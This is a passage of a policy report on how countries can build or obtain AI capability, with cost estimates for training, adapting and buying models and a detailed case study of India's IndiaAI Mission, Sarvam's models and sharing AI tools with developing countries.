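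Rules are the one layer that every state supplies itself. A parliament can require hospitals to keep patient records in the country, or to test a model before using it on patients. But a foreign company that dislikes the terms may choose not to offer its model there, and a government with a small market has little to bargain with.

### Training a model from scratch

The compute needed to train a language model is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations while the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more while the training program works out how to correct it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, that gives:

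6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and engineers who train large models often get about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, the training run would take about 583,000 chip-hours, or 24 days on a thousand chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $1.2 million.

The electricity demand is also modest. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a thousand need 1.4 megawatts, which many countries with weak grids could supply. Engineers save the model's state at intervals, so a power cut erases hours of work rather than the whole run.

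Published figures for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, suggest that the method is about right. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip performed about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, somewhat fewer than assumed above. Using the same $2 an hour, the company put the cost at $5.6 million, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments.

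The omitted costs are large. Developers usually train many small models before the big one, and some large runs fail. They must also collect and clean the data, then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Fifty engineers at $100,000 a year would cost $5 million, four times the compute bill in the example.

Running the model also costs money. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a hundred million exchanges of 3,000 tokens in a year would use a twentieth of the compute used to train it. At a hundred million exchanges a day, the year's total would be 18 times the training compute. The ratio would be even higher in chip time, because chips usually do fewer useful operations a second when they generate text.

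A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model, Apertus, from scratch on public supercomputers and released its parameters, data and training code, according to Mozilla. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The table compares it with the example, the threshold in China's draft and Grok 4, a frontier model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish such figures, and the frontier models of late 2026 may well have taken more.

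| Model | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.58 million | $1.2 million | 24 days |
| Apertus, larger version | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $8.8 million | 6 months |
| China's draft threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | 8 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 347 million | $694 million | 40 years |

All four rows assume the same speed and rent, so they are useful for comparison but don't show what anyone actually paid. The example has the same dimensions as the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023. With today's better data and methods, a model of that size would be much stronger, but still far behind the best. A middle-income country can afford to train a language model, but very few can afford to train a frontier model, and those few would have to train another within months to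 keep up.

### Adapting an open-weight model

A government can avoid most of this cost by starting from a model someone else has trained. Its engineers download the parameters, continue training on text in the local languages, add examples of the tasks they care about, test the result and run it on chips they own or rent. If they train a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 billion more tokens, the formula gives 8.4 × 10^21 operations, a hundredth of the earlier figure. A hundred chips would take two and a half days and cost about $12,000 to rent.

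The quality of the result depends largely on the starting model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337, while the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

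These numbers depend on the date, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters.

Other measures give longer gaps. In September, Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. For hacking and computer defence, Barry finds a lag of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. They still judge that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

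The best open-weight models are between three and seven months behind the closed models that the public can use, and further behind unreleased ones. A ministry that spends another four months adapting and testing an open-weight model will launch a service that is seven to eleven months behind. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot that explains pension rules, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid.

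The strongest open-weight models are also expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, 2 trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes of memory, which requires 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold them. Renting those chips for a year at $2 an hour each costs $438,000. A smaller model is much cheaper and is probably good enough for many public services.

A country can hold a model's parameters without knowing what went into them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code so that others can study or rebuild the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the full account of the data that the standard definition of open source requires. An adapted model also keeps the original model's tokeniser, so any extra cost of working in the local language remains.

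A country can keep a model it has already downloaded, but it may not be able to get the next one. China's draft gives officials more say over new releases, and Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

### Buying access on national terms

A government usually has to pay for access to the strongest models, but it can attach conditions. The company might agree to run the model in a data centre inside the country, keep the data there, let officials test new versions and give a year's notice before it withdraws one. In the earlier example of a clinic's chatbot, a hundred million questions a year cost between $200,000 and $600,000, depending on the language, which is about the same as renting 25 chips to run a large open-weight model. Paying by the token is cheaper than running one's own chips unless demand is high and steady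 enough to keep them busy all day.

The contract does not bind the supplier's government, and no American supplier can promise to defy an export order. A clause about where data is stored would not have protected anyone from the order of June 2026. After that order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users. A buyer can reduce the risk by having a second supplier from another country, or by keeping an open-weight model ready as a replacement, at somewhat lower quality.

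### Pooling with other states

Several governments can also share the cost of a computer, a model or a team. The compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million. Split equally among ten governments, that is about $14 million each, which many could afford even if they could not pay the full amount. Europe already shares costs this way for the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. The European Union paid for about half of it, and a group of European countries paid for the rest and divide their half of the machine's time according to how much each contributed.

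Pooling works less well when partners want different things. They have to agree on where to put the machine, whose languages get the most training data and who may use the finished model. The host country's law applies to the building, so the other partners depend somewhat less on a foreign company but more on a friendly government. They also still need American technology, since LUMI's main processors come from the American company AMD.

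| Route | Compute cost in the examples | Likely capability | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | $1.2 million to $139 million | Far below the frontier, except at the highest budgets | Chips |
| Adapting an open-weight model | $12,000, plus up to $438,000 a year to run it | Three to seven months behind at the start | Chips and other countries' future releases |
| Buying access | $200,000 to $600,000 a year | The best on public sale | The supplier and its government, every day |
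| Pooling | A tenth of any of these for each of ten partners | Whatever the joint budget buys | Chips, the host country and agreement among partners |

A country can combine these routes, and probably should. It might buy access to commercial models for most office work, keep an adapted open-weight model for hospitals and tax records, and train its own model only where no suitable one exists.

### Whether national models are worth it

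Critics of sovereign AI say that it duplicates a lot of work. If fifty countries each trained a model on the scale of Apertus, they would together spend about $440 million on compute, mostly to train models on the same web pages. Each model would probably be weaker than one that anybody can download for free. The fifty governments would also still have bought or rented foreign chips, so the foreign power they were worried about could still refuse to sell them more.

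This is a convincing argument against building national copies of general-purpose chatbots. Supporters reply that even partial control gives a government bargaining power, because a buyer with a working alternative can turn down a bad contract. That is true, but the alternative doesn't have to be a model the country trained itself. Since good open-weight models are free, the bargaining power comes mostly from having engineers and machines that can run one. Training a model may still be a good way to get such engineers.

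Supporters also point to continuity of service. A clinic whose software relied on Fable 5 would have needed a replacement overnight on 12 June, whereas one running a downloaded model on a local server would have been unaffected. An account with a rival company would also have solved the problem, and more cheaply. The local server is worth its extra cost if all the foreign suppliers might fail at once, for example because of sanctions, a war or an order from Washington to every American company. Even a server with foreign chips would help then, because a supplier can cut off access to a model in an afternoon, but existing machines would keep running for years under a chip embargo, giving the government time to find another source.

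The case for building a model is strongest where companies have no reason to sell one. Te reo Māori has almost no commercial market, so the broadcaster's speech models don't duplicate anyone else's work. Mozilla also describes a model that helps farmers in East Africa diagnose a sick cassava plant from a photograph and is small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Models like these need little compute. By the formula above, training a language model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 420 chip-hours, or less than $1,000 at the assumed rent. Most of the money goes on recording speakers, labelling photographs and paying people who know the language or the crop.

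## How far India has built its own AI

India has tried nearly all of these routes at once. Its engineers have trained language models from scratch, an Indian company sells access to Chinese open-weight models hosted in India, and tens of millions of Indians use American chatbots. The country has gained real control over data centres and speech technology, less over language models, and almost none over chips.

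### The IndiaAI Mission

The government's main AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission*, 2024). Its budget is Rs 10,372 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar, a rough rate also used for the conversions below. The money is for compute, data sets, applications, training, startup finance, safety work and an innovation centre.

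The outlay is an upper limit, and the government has been slow to allocate the money. The first three annual budgets together set aside about Rs 3,550 crore, a third of the outlay, and the finance ministry later sharply cut the first year's amount.

Private companies own most of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and bid to supply them. Startups, researchers and public bodies apply through a portal for time on them and pay part of the price. The state pays the rest. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115 an hour after three rounds. IANS (2026) reported from a ministerial reply in March that users pay around Rs 65, or 72 cents. The state therefore seems to cover a little over two fifths of the price.

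The government exceeded its original target of 10,000 GPUs, a figure cited in a member's question in the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The first round brought in 18,693, 12,896 of them Nvidia H100s, and the total had reached 38,231 by March 2026. By then officials had approved 190 projects, including 78 run by government bodies, 76 by startups and other small firms, and 27 by researchers.

India has found it easier to get chips than to find users for them. By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 GPUs running around the clock would deliver that many hours in about ten days. The approved total may exclude large allocations to model developers, whose projects the government lists separately. But a senior official told Business Standard in October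 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

The government's answer is to let suppliers sell GPU time at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world until Indian demand grows. For the next 10,000 GPUs, it also plans to buy five years of time in advance and pass it on to applicants. An official explaining the scheme used example prices of Rs 57 an hour for an Intel chip and Rs 168 for an AMD one. If the state bought every hour for five years, the 10,000 chips would cost about Rs 2,500 crore at the lower price and Rs 7,400 crore at the higher. The higher figure is 71% of the mission's total outlay. Taxpayers would then bear the cost of idle machines instead of suppliers.

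Two weeks after that report, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian AI builders struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Both accounts can be true, because a startup with many customers needs a large block of recent chips in one place for months. A pool that comes from fourteen companies and consists mainly of chips with a 2022 design may not offer that.

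Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the emphasis on chips. According to an analysis Sahdev cites from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, compute subsidies make up more than 40% of the budget. Sahdev argues that compute gets cheaper without public help, that chips are nearly worthless after about eight years, and that India's real advantage is its languages, which include 22 listed in the constitution and hundreds of others.

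The low uptake supports this. At a subsidy of Rs 50 an hour, the 9.3 million hours would cost the state about Rs 47 crore, out of more than Rs 4,000 crore meant for compute. The shortage that startups report is evidence against it, because a falling price doesn't help a company that can't get the chips.

The state is also buying its own computer for a government data centre in Delhi. Its speed is about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10^18 operations a second), roughly equal to 1,100 H100 chips if both speeds are measured the same way.

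### Sarvam's language models

The best-known Indian models come from Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru. It launched Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B on 18 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit, and published their parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters but use only about 2.4 billion and 10 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computing power needed to run them.

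Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion, entirely in India and on the mission's compute. The formula in the previous section puts the two runs at about 9.5 × 10^23 operations, or 660,000 hours on an H100. Even at the unsubsidised rate of Rs 115 an hour, that would cost Rs 7.6 crore ($840,000), less than a thousandth of the mission's outlay. Experiments, later training and salaries would add a good deal.

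Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, told the press that everything was "from scratch, with no data dependency", according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). Sarvam did build the 30B and 105B models from scratch, whereas its previous model, Sarvam-M, was an adaptation of one from the French company Mistral. But "no data dependency" is an overstatement, because the training text included general web data and many of the prompts used to teach the models to follow instructions came from open data sets, though Sarvam produced the answers itself.

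Sarvam 105B performs about as well as foreign open-weight models of similar size, according to the company's own figures. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), from an independent testing company, reports much less favourable results. The table compares both with two foreign models from the summer of 2025, GLM-4.5-Air from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

| Test | Who ran or reported it | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B |
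|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | Sarvam AI | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Sarvam AI | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Sarvam AI | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 |

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because many models now do well on the knowledge and science tests, so those tests barely distinguish between them, while the index includes harder practical work. On one of the harder tests, which involves completing tasks at a computer's command line, Sarvam 105B scored 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%. Sarvam did better at some other office-style tasks. Sarvam's smaller model scored 12 on the index, against 30 for the best rival of its size.

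Sarvam argues in its defence that the newest foreign models were built with far larger clusters and budgets. Artificial Analysis also points out that rivals of similar size use more parameters for each token, so they cost more to run. These points are fair when judging the engineers, but they matter less to a ministry, which can download the rivals for free too.

For public services, the worst result may be how often the models make up answers. Artificial Analysis found that both Sarvam models have high hallucination rates relative to their accuracy, because they are far more likely to attempt an answer when they should decline. A pensioner who gets a confident wrong answer about a deadline is worse off than one the chatbot refers to an office.

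In November an official said that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The official didn't name a test, and the percentage varies widely by test. Sarvam 105B scored 98% as high as Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on MMLU Pro, but 55% as high as gpt-oss-120B on the April index, where gpt-oss-120B was well behind the frontier.

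Sarvam has since improved its model. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the November version, Sarvam-105B-1711, matches Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on Sarvam's benchmarks and costs Rs 25 (28 cents) per million output tokens. Flash-Lite belongs to Google's cheapest range. A cheap model at that level is useful for answering routine questions in bulk, but it isn't close to Google's best models. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam also plans to build a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch and price it at a fifth of what global rivals charge.

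Sarvam should have an edge in Indian languages. To measure it, the company translated 110 English prompts into the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and wrote each translation in both its native script and the Latin letters that people use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared the answers of two models at a time. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and 84% of those on science, mathematics and coding.

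This is decent evidence of fluency, but weaker evidence of usefulness. Sarvam designed the test, and questions first written in English may not resemble what a farmer in Odisha would ask. Gemini's scores may also be unreliable in a language like Santali, which has little digital text. The saving on tokens is easier to trust, because anyone can count them. Sarvam built its tokeniser for all 22 languages and reports that it splits words into fewer pieces than other open models' tokenisers, especially in Odia, Santali and Manipuri, which reduces the extra cost of working in those languages.

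### BharatGen and the other models

The mission supports twenty models from twelve developers. Twelve of these models are large and multimodal, which means they handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property, but the state is to take 1% to 2% of one developer, Sarvam, in return for the subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

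BharatGen, a public consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is the main alternative to Sarvam. It trained its first text model, Param-1, from scratch on Hindi and English. Param-1 has 2.9 billion parameters, and a successor with 17 billion followed at the February summit. Both models are closer to the "small AI" that the World Bank recommends than to a rival for ChatGPT.

Other developers have released Avataar AI's video generator Varya, Gnani.AI's speech-to-speech model, Soket's EKA-1, and ZenteiQ's Dhir models, which have 2 and 5 billion parameters. In November 2026, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and several others expected their models to take another 12 to 15 months. The models would then arrive almost four years after the cabinet approved the mission and about a year before the five-year mission ends. Engineering accounts for only part of the delay. The government did not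 select Sarvam until April 2025, and the company launched its two models ten months later.

India's best results are in speech recognition. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compares the new Indian system of that name with two other Indian systems, Sarvam's Saaras v3 and the academic IndicConformer, and with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the error rates for six of the 17 languages.

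| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Saaras v3 | IndicConformer | SraVaani 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
| Gujarati | 19.1% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Assamese | 23.2% | 19.1% | 18.5% | 19.4% |
| Bengali | 24.7% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 19.8% |
| Kannada | 32.9% | 31.2% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| Konkani | 80.9% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 54.7% |

An Indian system has the lowest error rate in all six languages. The margin is tiny in Hindi and Gujarati and much larger in Bengali, Kannada and Konkani, though the Konkani figures come from only eleven minutes of audio. SraVaani's developers ran the comparison, but they reported that IndicConformer beat their own system in several languages, which makes the results more believable. Google has stronger models than Gemini 3 Flash, but specialised Indian systems can match a big foreign model in speech recognition, and they need far less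 compute than a frontier language model.

### AI on digital public infrastructure

India hopes to reach its large population by adding AI to systems people already use. Nearly every adult has a number in Aadhaar, the national identity system, and hundreds of millions of people pay each other through the payment system UPI. A developer who connects a service to these doesn't have to build a new way to identify users or send them money. AI could then add conversation in the user's own language, which the existing systems lack.

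Suppose a farmer phones to ask whether this season's subsidy has been paid. A speech recogniser turns the question into text, and a language model identifies the scheme and payment the caller means. The software checks the caller's identity and then looks up the record. The model writes a short reply, and another program reads it aloud. The farmer doesn't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

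An error early in the chain can make every later step wrong. At the best error rates in the table, software that needs two particular words, such as the name of the scheme and the month, recognizes both correctly about 74% of the time in Hindi and 53% in Kannada. These figures are rough because they treat errors as independent and ignore inserted words. The software can repeat the question back to the caller, which catches many mistakes but makes the call longer.

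The clearest case of a service on this scale is the monsoon forecasts that the agriculture ministry sent by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states in the summer of 2025. The forecasts combined two models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European weather centre, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records to predict when the monsoon would arrive. When the ministry surveyed farmers by telephone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31% to 52% said they had changed their planting plans, mostly when to prepare the land and sow.

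Farmers' own accounts, with no comparison group, can't establish that harvests improved. But the case illustrates how a country can benefit from AI it doesn't control. The two AI models came from abroad, while India supplied the rainfall records, the farmers' phone numbers and a channel the farmers trusted. Most of the value to the farmers probably depended on what India supplied.

The mission's own record is harder to assess. ANI, citing the government's August reply, reports that the mission's competitions have led to 62 prototypes and 20 AI solutions in public institutions. Without figures for users or results, it is unclear whether those 20 solutions are national services or small trials.

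### What remains foreign

India's subsidised compute is domestic on two of the three levels the Oxford researchers use. The machines are in India, and their owners include large Indian groups such as Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, but the chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google.

India is spending far more on chips than on AI itself. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second semiconductor programme of Rs 127,000 crore, about $14 billion, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is twelve times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay.

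The money will not soon produce a substitute for Nvidia's chips. Of the twelve projects that the first programme approved, nine package chips, which means putting finished chips into casings and connecting them, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). Two make compound semiconductors, mostly useful for power electronics and radio, and one is an ordinary chip factory. Indian engineers do design chips, but foreign factories make them. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that those factories had produced seven chips from 16 Indian designs by March 2026. The most advanced process it mentions is TSMC's 12-nanometre one, several generations older than the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's H100.

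Some of the software is foreign too. Sarvam AI compressed its larger model with an Nvidia toolkit. For its language test, it used Anthropic's Claude to write the reference answers and Google's Gemini as the judge. Sarvam could replace Claude and Gemini with open-weight models if it had to, so the dependence is mild.

Foreign companies dominate everyday use of AI in India. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, more than in any country except the United States. Much of the coming data-centre capacity will also be foreign. In late 2025 Google said it would invest $15 billion over five years, centred on a site in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft said it would invest $17.5 billion over four years. Together these pledges are about 28 times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay, though companies do not always carry out such plans.

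India's diplomats have so far worked more to secure the supply of foreign technology than to replace it. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. In a joint statement on trade that month, India and the United States said they expected more sales of GPUs to India. At the AI summit, OpenAI and the Tata group announced a partnership on data centres in India. None of this would prevent an order like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June. However, the American chip rule of November did not list India among the countries where Washington fears chips will be diverted, and good relations may have helped.

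### The dispute over Chinese models

In mid-November Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that rents out access to several AI models on computers in India. It includes Sarvam's own model and open-weight models from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, describes an angry reaction online. That same week, the newspaper's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) had reported that Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, was warning about dependence on foreign AI.

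The company was already handling over 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If each exchange used 3,000 tokens, as in the earlier example of a clinic's chatbot, that would be over 150 million exchanges a day. The real number is probably much lower, because programs that carry out long tasks use many more tokens than a short conversation does.

Kumar replied that building models takes a lot of capital and that revenue from selling tokens pays for it. Raghavan said that private investors had paid for all the chips behind the service. He also argued that hosting the models in India protects users' data, since Indians would otherwise "pay for the tokens and then double-pay with their own data". According to *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the government accepted this defence. The government denied any misuse of the mission's support, saying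 it was for developing Indian models and was separate from the company's commercial services.

The founders have a good case if the standard is control. DeepSeek cannot switch off a model on an Indian server, and Beijing cannot read users' questions there, whereas an Indian who uses ChatGPT has neither protection. But Sarvam still depends on China for later versions and, awkwardly, customers seem to want the Chinese model a great deal.

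In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that the public may ask what a subsidised company delivers, but they blame policy more than Sarvam. In their view, India picks a few companies and gives them chips without creating the wider industry that would make building models a sound business. Sarvam's choice to rent out other people's models fits this explanation, because a company with enough paying customers for its own models would have less reason to do so.

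The state could become that customer. Officials told Business Standard in November that the government is likely to push public bodies in critical sectors such as defence and aerospace towards Indian models, and might ask some departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. This would guarantee demand and keep sensitive work away from foreign companies. But a rule based on who developed a model could also exclude DeepSeek running on an Indian server, where the risk of a cut-off is small. Departments that face the most dangerous adversaries would also have weaker tools than those adversaries.

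### Who benefits within India

The benefits are likely to be uneven across India's languages and regions. Sarvam's tokeniser helps the smaller languages it supports, but a large part of the company's multilingual training went to the ten most widely spoken. Even the best speech recognition system tested gets about half the words wrong in Konkani, and for hundreds of other languages nobody has compared the systems.

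The government has addressed regional access mainly through training. In July 2025 it told parliament that it had approved 27 data and AI labs in smaller cities, according to Storyboard18. By August 2026 it had also approved 58 AI centres of excellence across the country, of which 22 had started, in 13 of India's 36 states and territories. Labs can help students in small towns find work in AI, but they do much less for older people there who need a service that understands them on an ordinary phone.

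### What a smaller country could copy

The IndiaAI Mission's outlay is 79 cents for each of India's roughly 1.45 billion people. At the same rate, a country of 14 million, such as Rwanda, would spend $11 million over five years, or $2.2 million a year. On the earlier figures, that would pay for 25 rented chips to run one of the largest open-weight models, at a total of $438,000 a year, and about 17 engineers at $100,000 each. It wouldn't pay for a general-purpose model that anyone would choose over the free ones, since India has spent much more and hasn't clearly built one.

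India can afford to train small models for one language. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) presents a Tamil model as a playbook for other under-represented languages, and surveys earlier attempts. One of them, Tamil-800M, has 653 million parameters and a training set of 4 billion Tamil tokens. If its developers used each token once, the formula gives a training time of 11 hours on a single H100, which would cost $22 to rent. Sarvam-1, also in the survey, has 2 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, so it would take 33,000 hours and cost about $67,000.

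Training is this cheap only because there is so little text, and a model trained on so little will be poor at most things, so most of the open Tamil models in the survey adapt a foreign one. Tamil has more than 80 million speakers and a long written literature. A country whose main language has a tenth as much text would do better to pay for recordings and transcripts first. It could start with speech recognition, where small specialised systems have done best in India.

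India's trouble in filling its GPUs shows the risk of buying chips before there is demand for them. A large country can hope that demand will catch up, or it can sell the spare hours abroad, but a small one that buys a thousand chips before it has users may find that they become outdated while sitting unused. Renting by the hour costs more per chip, but the country doesn't end up owning idle machines.

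Some of India's advantages are hard for other countries to copy, however much they spend. Sarvam could raise $300 million from private investors because its home market is so large, and Indian conglomerates were already rich enough to build data centres. Even so, Sarvam turned to Chinese models for revenue within nine months of launching its own. A company in a country of 14 million would probably have to do so from the start, and its government would be wise to plan for that in the subsidy contract.

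## How Global South countries can share AI tools and resources

When Jaishankar asked developing countries on 22 September to share the AI tools they had built, some of India's were already freely available. A ministry in Malawi or Nepal can download the two models Sarvam released in February without asking permission. Using them is harder, because the ministry also needs computers, recordings in its own languages, engineers, and funding that continues after the first grant ends.

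### One tool, from India to Malawi

Suppose India offers Malawi the farmers' phone line described in the previous section, so that callers can ask in Chichewa whether their fertiliser subsidy has arrived.

Sarvam's Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so neither the company nor the Indian government could take back a version that Malawi had downloaded. But the licence covers only the model. If Malawi's records of farmers and payments are on paper, the phone line can't look them up.

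Sarvam's larger model needs 105 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. It would fit on two 80-gigabyte chips, which cost about $35,000 a year to rent at the $2 per chip per hour used earlier. Malawi would have to rent them in South Africa, the only African country with such chips for hire in the Oxford count, or buy machines and keep them powered.

Sending the questions to India would be far cheaper. Sarvam charges 28 cents per million output tokens for its newest version, so five million calls a year with answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,400, plus a charge for the input. But the farmers' details would leave the country, and Sarvam could end the service.

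Adapting the tool is harder. Sarvam built its tokeniser for Indian languages, so it helps little with Chichewa. Malawi would also need to record speech and pay people to transcribe it. If each transcribed hour costs $100, a thousand hours would cost $100,000, nearly three years' rent for the chips. Engineers would also have to add local crops and subsidy schemes, and follow Malawian law on who may hear a caller's records.

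The same tool would be much easier to adapt for India's neighbours. The 22 languages in India's constitution include Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, which are official languages of Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Callers in Dhaka and Kolkata speak Bengali differently, but engineers in Dhaka could start from a system that gets about four in five Bengali words right.

The phone line would also need staff and call time. Five local engineers at $30,000 each would cost $150,000 a year, and five million three-minute calls at a cent a minute would cost another $150,000. With chips, which account for a tenth of the spending, the total is about $335,000 a year. These prices are assumptions, but they show why a free model saves a ministry less than it might expect. The most likely failure is that a donor pays for the launch, the grant ends, and the engineers leave for better-paid jobs.

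### What governments endorsed at the AI Impact Summit

In February, governments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi endorsed a declaration that mentions several schemes for sharing AI tools and resources. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the full text. The table lists those most relevant to access.

| Scheme | Purpose | What the governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation | They "take note" of it as voluntary and non-binding |
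| Global AI Impact Commons | Copying successful uses of AI from one region to another | They take note of it as voluntary |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practice for secure AI | They recognise its development as voluntary and non-binding |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capabilities | They take note of it as voluntary |
| Platform for social empowerment | Exchanging knowledge and methods that can grow | They take note of its development as voluntary |

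In diplomatic language, taking note of a charter means acknowledging that it exists, which is weaker than welcoming or adopting it. The declaration specifies no sums of money, deadlines or shares of compute, and it assigns no staff to run the schemes.

Malawi could use the Global AI Impact Commons to find the Indian phone line and the Trusted AI Commons to find ways of testing it. For chips, it would have to look to the Charter, which doesn't require any government to provide them. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM therefore overstated the declaration's scope when it described it as focused on democratising compute and as a roadmap for the Global South to build its own technology. The governments recognised that AI resources should be more affordable but didn't settle who would pay.

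Countries give up little by endorsing the declaration, which helps to explain why support is so broad. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel have all endorsed it. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsers at the end of the summit. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, and the ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

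According to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, about 118 countries took part in the summit, so more than two dozen of them have not endorsed its main text. The endorsers include all 27 members of the European Union but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. South Africa, Nigeria, Ghana and Malawi are missing. Some of these governments may just not have finished the paperwork. Still, it is awkward that a declaration about access has much broader support in Europe than in Africa, the continent with the least compute.

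There is little public evidence so far that the schemes have moved tools between countries. Jaishankar recalled the summit in his UN address, but in the reported remarks he named no tool that had reached another country through it. The AI paragraph in the Permanent Mission of India's priorities paper for the UN session includes the phrase "democratising AI resources" but does not refer to any of the schemes. This is weak evidence of failure, because a shared library can be useful without ministers talking about it, and seven months is a short time to set one up.

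### What BRICS agreed

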